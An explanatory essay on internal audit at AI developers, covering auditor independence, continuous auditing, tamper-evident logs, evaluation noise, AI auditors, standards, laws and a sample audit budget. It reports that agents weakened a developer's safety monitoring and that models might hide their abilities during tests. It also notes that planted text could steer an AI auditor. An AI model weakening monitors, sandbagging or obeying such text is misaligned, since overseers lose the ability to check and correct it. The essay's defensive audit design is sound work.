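When auditors examine a deployment service, the engineer who built it may understand it best. The IIA allows other departments to lend specialists as guest auditors. But it warns of self-review bias, which makes people less critical of their own work, and familiarity bias, which leads them to rely on assumptions from past experience. A guest auditor who will soon return to the audited team has a further reason to be lenient.

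The experiments that Barr-Pulliam reviews give mixed evidence on self-review. In a 1985 study by Plumlee, internal auditors designed a set of controls and later reviewed either their own or someone else's. Those who reviewed their own rated the controls as stronger and the malfunctions as less severe. In 1992 Church and Schneider found that helping to design a system had no significant effect on later audit work. In 1996 Brody and Kaplan found that auditors who had made an initial budget decision stuck to it despite new information suggesting they should revise it.

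Given this evidence, the builder should explain the system and help find the logs, but should not choose the tests, judge the results or rate the findings. An engineer from another team can write the tests. The auditors should check the builder's most important statements against the system and disclose the builder's role in the report.

Assigning an engineer who didn't build the system takes longer. If that engineer needs three weeks to learn it, half of a six-week audit is gone. The builder may also know of a weakness that no outsider would think to test, though the auditors can learn some of what the builder knows by asking how they would break the system. Waiting 12 months before letting the builder audit the system would avoid the presumption of bias, but the company would make another 12,000 production changes in that time, and much of the builder's knowledge could be out of date.

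### How closely auditors should work with managers

Agile auditing brings auditors and managers closer together. According to the IIA's summary of Wright's book, conventional auditors keep their distance from managers to protect their independence, while agile auditors include managers in the project team. Managers and auditors discuss and vet the results together. The *Agile Manifesto for Internal Audit* from ISACA, an association for IT auditors, argues that independent judgement doesn't require distance from the rest of the business.

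The sprint audit at the example company shows the advantages. The release manager's explanation led the auditors to the emergency route early enough for managers to fix it during the audit. Auditors who worked less closely with staff might have reported one late approval and missed its cause.

But a less honest release manager could have offered a harmless explanation and steered the auditors away from the emergency route. Managers who always interpret the evidence first can influence what the auditors ask next, even if they never dispute a finding. Joint vetting also leaves it unclear who decides when the two sides disagree.

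It would help if auditors and managers agreed from the start that managers can correct facts, but only auditors decide what to test and how serious a problem is. For example, auditors should drop a finding that a release went out before it was approved if the release manager shows that a server's clock was six hours wrong and the approval came first.

The chief audit executive can look for undue influence by comparing draft and final ratings over a year. Managers rarely ask for a harsher rating, so most changes can be expected to make the rating milder. Frequent changes of this kind without new evidence would be a warning sign, especially if they mostly benefit the managers who work most closely with the auditors. Moving auditors between teams every year or two would also help.

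The IIA warns against basing auditors' pay or performance reviews mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit. An agile audit team can still measure managers' satisfaction, but it should use the results to improve communication rather than to set bonuses. The IIA also warns against rewarding auditors for the number of findings, which would encourage them to exaggerate small problems.

### An experiment on continuous auditing and dual roles

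Barr-Pulliam tested whether continuous auditing and a mix of assurance and consulting work affect what auditors would report. In the study, 188 practising internal auditors with an average of 12 years' experience read about a manufacturing company where a division's vice president was about to miss an annual bonus. The vice president could reach the profit target by lowering the estimate of customer debts that would go unpaid or, in another version of the case, by cutting the advertising budget.

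Barr-Pulliam also randomly varied whether internal audit examined the division continuously, with automated software, or once every three years, and whether internal audit's assurance and consulting functions were separate or combined. Participants rated how likely the vice president was to manipulate the profit, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely), and said whether they would report any manipulation they found.

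| Audit frequency and roles | Expected likelihood of manipulation | Would report it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, separate roles | 5.3 | 73% |
| Continuous, combined roles | 6.4 | 66% |
| Every three years, separate roles | 7.2 | 67% |
| Every three years, combined roles | 7.5 | 48% |

The participating auditors rated manipulation by managers as least likely when auditors worked continuously and kept the two roles separate. Managers might not behave as these auditors expect.

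Barr-Pulliam concludes that separating the roles was the main influence on reporting, but the experiment is only weak evidence that it matters more than continuous auditing. Separating the roles raised the share who would report from about 57% to 70%, and continuous auditing raised it by almost as much, about 12 percentage points. The effect of separating the roles narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), and continuous auditing had no significant effect overall.

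Both continuous auditing and separate roles made participants more likely to report the cut in advertising, but neither significantly affected whether they reported the change to the debt estimate. Barr-Pulliam had made no prediction about this difference, so another study is needed to confirm it.

The method didn't appear to make auditors less willing to report, which is reassuring for a company considering continuous auditing. But the participants were judging an imaginary vice president. The case described the consulting role in a single sentence, and none of the participants had built the controls in question. An auditor who has spent months helping a team with its monitoring may find it much harder to report that team's failures.

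### Who checks the audit tools

If auditors use scripts to check management's monitor, someone has to check those scripts, and someone else has to check that person's work. Each level has less to examine than the one before, so the company doesn't need to keep adding checkers indefinitely. The example company makes 12,000 production changes a year, but its auditors might edit their scripts only 40 times. A second auditor can read every edit, and an outside reviewer could examine the records of those 40 reviews in a few days.

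Seeded failures also limit the problem, because they reveal what a script misses without anyone having to trust the script or its author.

Audit scripts need the same change control that auditors expect of engineers. Auditors should keep the scripts in a separate repository, require a second auditor to approve each edit, and run every new version on a stored set of valid and faulty cases. The nightly job should record the hash of the script it ran, so that a reviewer can confirm it was the approved version. Anyone who turns off a test should have to give a reason and an end date. If the team is too small to review its own scripts, it can hire an outside specialist or borrow an engineer whose work the scripts don't check.

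These precautions fail if the engineers being audited administer the servers that run the scripts, because they could change the results directly. The IIA requires an external assessment of the audit function at least once every five years, so outside reviewers may come too late to notice such changes. The example company would release 130 model updates in five years.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi argued in *Restoring auditor credibility* (2004) that auditors' main weakness was a lack of independence rather than skill. To check auditors more continuously, they proposed a "black box" log, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, of what auditors did, how they dealt with management, and which measures and models they chose. A third party would control the log, and nobody could edit it. Outsiders could then review the audit itself, and auditors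 would find it harder to hide a favour to management.

The proposal was a response to failures by external auditors, but an internal audit team could use a simpler version. At the example company, the log could record every test result, threshold change, suppressed alarm and altered rating. Each entry would include a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry would change all the later hashes. Every night, the system would send the latest hash to an outside firm that reports to the audit committee. If someone later rewrote the log, its hashes would no longer match those the firm had received.

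Such a log contains only what people record, so a manager who wants a finding softened can avoid it by asking in person. Auditors may also write fewer notes if they know that outsiders may read them. An attacker could use the full log to find the company's weaknesses, so there is good reason to send the outside firm only the hashes until it needs to investigate something.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring, so companies have good reason to prevent the systems they audit from tampering with audit logs. At the example company, agents and the engineers who run them could add records to the log but not change or delete any. The log would sit in a separate account, and neither group would have its administrator credentials.

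### AI auditors with the same blind spots

A language model that reviews another model's work may make the same mistakes, especially if both come from the same developer or learned from similar data. Suppose an AI agent at the example company makes 1,000 coding faults a year, catches 900 of them itself and misses 100. An AI auditor also finds 90% of the 1,000 faults, but 880 of those it finds are ones the agent had already caught. It finds only 20 of the 100 that the agent missed, so 80 go undetected. If the two systems' mistakes were unrelated, the auditor would find about 90 of those 100, and only about ten would go undetected.

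The auditors should therefore measure an AI auditor on faults that the audited system missed, such as those that customers, incidents or human reviewers revealed. Using a model from a different developer may help, but the auditors need to test whether it does. People should also plant some faults for this test and read a random sample of the work that both systems approved.

If an AI developer uses its own newest model as the auditor, each release changes both the auditor and the system it checks. The example company's auditors could avoid this by using an older, fixed version of the model.

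The AI auditor should also work from original records. If it reads only an agent's summary of what the agent did, it may accept the agent's errors as facts. The summary could contain text that the auditor mistakes for instructions, so the auditing software should mark everything from the audited system as evidence. The AI auditor should not be able to change the log, turn off a test or close a finding.

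## Applying these methods at an AI developer

Rolling plans, sprints and automated tests are of little use to a company that has no internal audit function. None of the leading AI developers Schuett looked at seemed to have one, or a chief risk officer or board risk committee. Schuett used only public information, so a company could have had an audit team without mentioning it.

Developers publish much more about their models and their security. Gomez and colleagues list evaluations by METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and Irregular (which tests their skill at cyberattacks). Developers also hold security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2. But as of December 2025 there was little evidence that anyone checked whether these companies' governance worked, or whether they followed their own safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to stronger safeguards as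 their models become more capable.

Stock market listings may lead to more disclosure. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function and gives newly listed ones a year to set it up, while Nasdaq has no such rule. However, an audit team that a company creates for its listing may work mainly on financial controls. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed for years, and a group-wide audit team there could do its job without reviewing any model evaluations.

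To judge internal audit at an AI developer, an outsider would need to know whether the audit plan includes model safety, what the auditors are allowed to see, and which of their findings managers have not resolved. Companies in any industry rarely publish these details, and a job advertisement for an auditor shows only that the company is hiring.

The auditors' independence also depends on who controls the board, because a chief audit executive who reports to the board can only be as independent as the directors are willing to be. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special share. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects board members.

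### The case for internal audit and its limits

Schuett argues that developers have strong reasons to judge their own safety work favourably. Their safety frameworks commit them to pause if a model's safeguards are too weak for its abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have an incentive to find them adequate. An auditor who attends the meetings, interviews staff and reads the documents could tell whether the company is following its framework in substance or only meeting its formal requirements.

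Evaluations can also mislead the people who rely on them, and Schuett suggests what an auditor could do in each case.

| Why an evaluation may mislead | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested for a particular ability | Compare the company's list of tests with those of other developers |
| Laboratory results may not predict behaviour in real use | Try to predict later results from early ones, and report how often this works |
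| The people who build the model often run the tests | Attend discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations |
| A model might hide its abilities during tests | Have specialists test how well it can deceive |

The board would benefit too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of the directors had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. They reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett uses the case to show how much can depend on what a board knows, but doesn't claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

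Schuett's third argument is that whistleblowers could go to internal audit. An engineer whose manager wants to release a dangerous model, for example, could report it to auditors who are independent of that manager but still inside the company, so sensitive information would not have to leave the company. Internal auditors don't typically do this, and it would work only if staff trusted them.

The main drawback is that audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks an internal audit would probably have found flaws in the risk assessment, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. At the example company, a one-month delay would hold up two updates. Auditors can avoid some delays by testing the evaluation process between releases, when a finding doesn't hold up a release, but a serious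 flaw in the evaluation of a finished model will still cause a delay.

Senior managers can also gain informal control over internal audit, even if its formal reporting lines are sound. Schuett therefore thinks developers also need outside auditors and independent red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. The benefits of internal audit depend on the people who do it, and few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests that developers hire both AI experts and auditors and train each group in the other's field.

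Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. They mostly show associations, which may arise because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. There is no direct evidence yet from AI developers, so the case for internal audit at these companies is based on evidence from other industries.

### Three layers of audit

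Gomez and colleagues divide the work into audits of models, the systems around them, and governance. Each type of audit leaves out something that another has to cover.

| Layer | Typical question | What it can't show | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the safeguards block harmful answers when someone attacks them? | Whether a thief could copy the model | Tests on each update, and a full audit every three to six months |
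| System | Would staff notice misuse and stop it? | How often attacks succeed | Continuous automated tests and a yearly audit |
| Governance | Did the right people decide on the release, with the right information? | Whether the technical controls work | A yearly audit, and a rapid review after a reorganisation |

Model audits cost the most because they need scarce specialists and can delay releases. Governance audits cost the least because auditors can do most of the work by interviewing people and reading documents. A company that chose its audits by price would therefore mostly audit its governance and learn little about its models.

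Findings about governance can expire quickly, although Gomez and colleagues rank them as the most durable and findings about models as the shortest-lived. During OpenAI's board crisis, an audit of the board's power to dismiss the chief executive could have become obsolete within a week. People can also ignore a rule that has not changed. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, an airliner that suffered two fatal crashes, but auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

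With the following invented numbers, governance findings last longer on average than findings about how the model behaves, as the ranking implies. Suppose each of the example company's 26 updates a year has a 5% chance of overturning a finding about the model's behavior. That finding has about a 26% chance (0.95²⁶) of still holding after a year. Suppose also that the company changes who decides on releases once every two years on average, at unpredictable times. A finding about those decisions has about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of still holding after a year.

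Auditors can leave a governance finding alone until an event overturns it, as long as someone tells them about the event. Everyone at the company knows about a reorganisation, for example, on the day it happens. Auditors have to keep retesting findings about model behaviour, and about whether people obey a rule, because these can stop being true without anyone noticing, as when an update weakens a safeguard.

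### What is new for the auditor

Much of an AI developer's release process resembles that of any software company. The table lists four differences and, for each, the evidence auditors could collect automatically and what would still require judgement.

| Difference | Evidence to collect automatically | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results are noisy | Every run of every evaluation, including abandoned ones | Whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities |
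| Staff use models before release | Who used each unreleased model, when, and with which tools | Whether the use was worth the risk |
| Instructions and safeguards change without a new model | Each change, and the results of a fixed set of harmful requests before and after it | Which changes need a full evaluation |
| Training runs are themselves risky | Approvals, size of the run, network connections and alerts | Whether strange behaviour is a software fault or a warning about the model |

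Noise matters most when a score is close to a limit. Suppose the example company is not allowed to release a model that succeeds at more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a new model's true success rate is 22%. If the testers give it 200 attempts, chance alone will bring the score to 20% or lower about 28% of the time. If they run the evaluation five times and report only the lowest score, the model will pass about 80% of the time.

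This can happen without anyone cheating. A team may find a fault in its test software after each bad result, fix it and rerun the evaluation, but never look for faults after a good result. An auditor who sees only the final report can't detect this. If a script recorded the start of every run in a store the evaluation team can't edit, the auditor would see the other four results and could ask why the team discarded them.

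Controls on releases don't cover models that staff use before release. If the example company's staff use each new model for six weeks before customers get it, three unreleased models are in use at any time. One of them might already be writing code for the company's own systems. According to Gomez and colleagues, outside assurance mostly doesn't cover the risks of such use. Internal auditors are better placed to examine these risks, and they could start by asking whether anyone has to approve a model before staff may use it.

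Safeguards and standing instructions may change many times between model updates. Rerunning a fixed set of harmful requests after each change takes little work, but engineers who know the requests may adjust the safeguards to block those specific ones. The auditors should keep a second set secret and replace part of it every few months. If the safeguards block 99% of the known requests but only 90% of the secret ones, the published 99% figure overstates how well they work.

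Training runs, like releases, need controls that act before harm occurs. A thief could copy the model during training, and a model that learns by acting in a test environment might reach systems outside that environment. The company could require approval to start each run and stop the run automatically if the model opens an unexpected network connection. Auditors can test the automatic stop by triggering it in a small, harmless run.

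### Standards for continuous auditing of AI

The idea of auditing AI systems continuously took shape around 2022, when few AI auditing tools could repeat their checks regularly and automatically.

The most developed method since then is Continuous Auditing-Based Conformity Assessment (CABCA). *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) presents the method and tries it on a system that answers questions about medical images. ETSI, a European standards body, then published it as a technical specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, April 2026) applies the method to the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models.

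A company that uses CABCA first collects the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to one AI system. It then turns each requirement into something a program can measure, and specifies a limit, the reason for that limit, and how often to measure. The program gathers the data, compares it with the limit, and updates a public or internal statement of whether the system conforms.

Planned events, such as a scheduled date or a new version of the model, can trigger a check. Warning signs can also trigger one, such as a security anomaly, a drop in performance, or data drift, meaning the data the system now receives differs from the data it was trained on.

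In one of ETSI's two invented examples, an assistant summarises customer support messages, and the company wants to keep names, email addresses and phone numbers out of the summaries and logs. A program scans them every week and after every new version. It finds personal data in 0.3% of them, below the limit of 0.5%, so the system passes.

An auditor should ask how many items the scanner checked, which the sample report omits. If it found three leaks in 1,000 items, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%, and the pass would mean little. If it found 30 in 10,000, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 0.4%, and the pass would be convincing. The scanner also misses some leaks. If it catches only half, the true rate is 0.6% and the system should have failed. ETSI's rules require the company to document such uncertainty, including uncertainty from any AI inside the testing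 tool, but its example doesn't show how to account for it.

The other example uses the population stability index, a common measure of drift. The program sorts the data into groups and compares each group's current share, *p*, with its share in the training data, *q*:

index = sum of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*) over all groups

Suppose that half the orders in a shop's training data came from phones, and three quarters of its current orders do. The index is 0.25 × ln(1.5) + (−0.25) × ln(0.5), or about 0.27. In ETSI's example, a sales forecasting system reaches the same value, which is above the limit of 0.20. The system therefore loses its conforming status, and the company has eight days to retrain it.

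The index would be poor at detecting dangerous use of a chatbot, because dangerous requests are such a small share of the total. If requests for help with weapons rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the index would be only 0.002, a hundredth of the limit. An AI developer would have to count these requests separately to notice the increase. It could still use the index to notice that customers now do different work with the model, which is a good reason to reconsider the model's evaluations.

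ETSI allows an outside body to assess the results, a certification body to use them to issue and withdraw certificates, or the company to assess itself. In a self-assessment, the company chooses the measurements, runs them, reviews the results and records its own status. ETSI still asks for independence, even though the same organisation is both the assessor and the one being assessed. Under the three lines model, self-assessment is management monitoring unless internal audit tests it separately.

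BABL AI's *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* raises another objection, that continuous assurance depends on an audit at a particular moment and that ETSI's own design relies on one. The objection is fair, although BABL AI is an AI audit firm and benefits from demand for audits. In ETSI's process, people review and approve the measurements at the start and again only after significant changes. As with the baseline method, the later results then depend on that first approval. Internal auditors could usefully spend their time on it and leave the weekly measurements to the second line.

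### Developers' own checks and outside reviews

AI developers already run some recurring checks. OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors evaluations and every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a report every three to six months and allows for outside review.

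METR, an outside organization, has reviewed Anthropic's reports. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and a completed checklist of assumptions for a pilot report in 2025. METR then assessed where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, mostly without inspecting the sensitive records behind the answers.

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Misaligned models pursue goals that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic shared with METR but left out of the public version also led METR to think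 that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

| Check | Type | What is left for internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of training runs | Management monitoring | Whether the monitor covers every run, and what people do about its alerts |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Management's account of its own risks | Whether the original records support each statement |
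| METR's review of a risk report | Outside review | Whether managers fix the weaknesses, and what changes before the next review |

At OpenAI, an internal auditor could compare the list of monitored runs with the list of all jobs on the company's training computers. A model may start a run below the capability threshold and end above it, so the company also has to decide when monitoring begins. If it waits for an evaluation at the end of the run, the most dangerous part may go unmonitored. An auditor could pick ten past runs that ended above the threshold and check when monitoring started in each.

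An internal auditor at Anthropic could trace statements in a risk report back to their sources. If a report said that staff reviewed all serious alerts within a day, the auditor could take 60 of those alerts from the original logs and check when each was reviewed. An outside reviewer who has only a written answer can judge whether it is plausible but can't verify it.

METR's review appeared about three months after the date of the claim it examined, and in that time the example company would have shipped six updates. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could shorten this delay, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept them whatever its rivals do. They would not replace internal auditors, who also examine matters such as payroll, emergency releases and complaint handling. But METR is freer to publish unwelcome conclusions because its staff's careers don't depend on the developer.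 The company's board should want both evaluators and internal auditors, and the auditors should follow up METR's criticisms as they would their own findings.

### What the law requires

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its eighth commitment, according to Gomez and colleagues, a company must define and document who is responsible for assessing how it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose internal auditors, outsiders or both to do this work. CABCA is also optional, and ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't explicitly require it.

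California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies most of its duties to large developers of the most powerful models. They must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The framework must describe the governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the law doesn't require these to include internal audit.

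New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

These deadlines are much shorter than an audit cycle, but they start only once a company knows about the incident, so they don't ensure that it finds failures quickly. A developer that took six months to notice a failed safeguard could still report it on time, and a company that doesn't look for incidents will have fewer to report. Auditors could test both detection and reporting with a drill, in which they plant harmless signs of an incident and time how long staff take to notice them and prepare a report.

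Schuett argues that society shouldn't rely on developers to set up internal audit voluntarily, and that regulation may eventually have to require it, as it does in banking. None of these three sets of rules clearly requires an internal audit function.

### Giving auditors access to sensitive information

Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI developer, that could include model weights and instructions for bypassing safeguards. Each additional person with access gives thieves another way to reach this material, so the company has to decide how auditors can examine it safely.

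Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four types. Restricting each type limits what the auditors can conclude.

| Information | Examples | What auditors can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | Evaluation methods, system documents | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether people follow the control |
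| Technical | Model weights, logs, evaluation results | Whether the technical control works |

Under a tiered access system, each auditor can see only what their task requires. General auditors read policies, minutes and personnel records through the company's normal systems. A few technical specialists examine model weights, attack logs and the results of dangerous-capability tests in a clean room, a closed computing environment with no connection to outside networks and no way to export data.

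In the clean room, the specialist works on a remote desktop with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture turned off, and can access only approved models. The system logs everything they do. For the most sensitive material, such as the keys that protect the weights, they may have to work in a secure room at the company's headquarters. The company can also limit how long an auditor has access and how many records they can open. Apollo Research worked under such limits when it examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

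Auditors often need less information than they ask for. For the version test, a program in the clean room can compare the hashes and return only "match" or "no match", so auditors don't need to see the weights. To check whether staff investigated dangerous requests, an auditor could read the time and outcome of each case and open the full text of only a small random sample.

These precautions threaten the auditors' independence. If the security team runs the clean room, it can see which files the auditors open and may learn which of its controls they suspect. The session logs should therefore go to someone outside the audited team. The auditors also need to take notes of their conclusions out of the room, and a reviewer can check these for secrets first. If that reviewer works for the audited team, the team can remove criticism along with the secrets, so a specialist who reports to the chief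 audit executive would be a better choice.

Employees can usually get this access more safely than outsiders because they already work within the company's security systems. Outsiders bring skills and credibility that the company may lack. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who hires outside specialists for particular audits and limits what each can see. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should give only limited assurance and explain in the report what they couldn't examine.

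### A year's programme for the example company

The example company's auditors have about 1,150 days a year for audits. The table shows how they could divide 750 of those days among six areas. The figures are rough estimates and exclude the audited teams' time. For example, the figure for release approvals consists of 90 days for a sprint audit, 20 for testing management's monitoring and 20 for maintaining the nightly test.

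| Area | Method | Frequency | Trigger for an extra check | Auditor days | What stays unassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Script that records every run, and sprint audits | Nightly, and twice a year | New evaluation method, or a score near the limit | 180 | Abilities that the tasks don't reveal |
| Safeguards and standing instructions | Known and secret sets of harmful requests, and a full audit | After each change, and once a year | A new way around the safeguards | 110 | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
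| Release approvals | Version test, tests of management's monitoring, and a sprint audit | Nightly, quarterly and once a year | Emergency release, or a redesigned pipeline | 130 | Whether approvers understood the results |
| Unreleased models and weight security | Tests of access logs, and an audit in the clean room | Nightly, and once a year | Unexplained access or a large data transfer | 140 | Theft that leaves no record |
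| Training runs | Comparison of all runs with approvals and monitoring records, and a review of alerts | Daily, and quarterly | A run that exceeds its approved size, or a model that reaches outside its test environment | 110 | Harmful goals that haven't affected behaviour |
| Governance of releases | Interviews and documents, and a rapid review when needed | Once a year | Reorganisation, or an objection that managers overruled | 80 | Private pressure that nobody recorded |

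Of the other 400 days, audits of incident response and the deletion of customer data take 120. If every quarter is like the second, follow-up on old findings takes another 120, plan reviews take 32, and the reserve for surprises takes 120. That leaves eight days for payroll, purchasing and everything else a company's auditors normally examine.

An average-sized team is therefore too small for this programme, even with automated tests and shorter audits. Each additional auditor would add about 150 days. The company could instead hire outside specialists for the two evaluation audits, which need the scarcest skills and take up most of the 180 days in the first row. If the board does neither, it should decide for itself which of the six areas to audit less.
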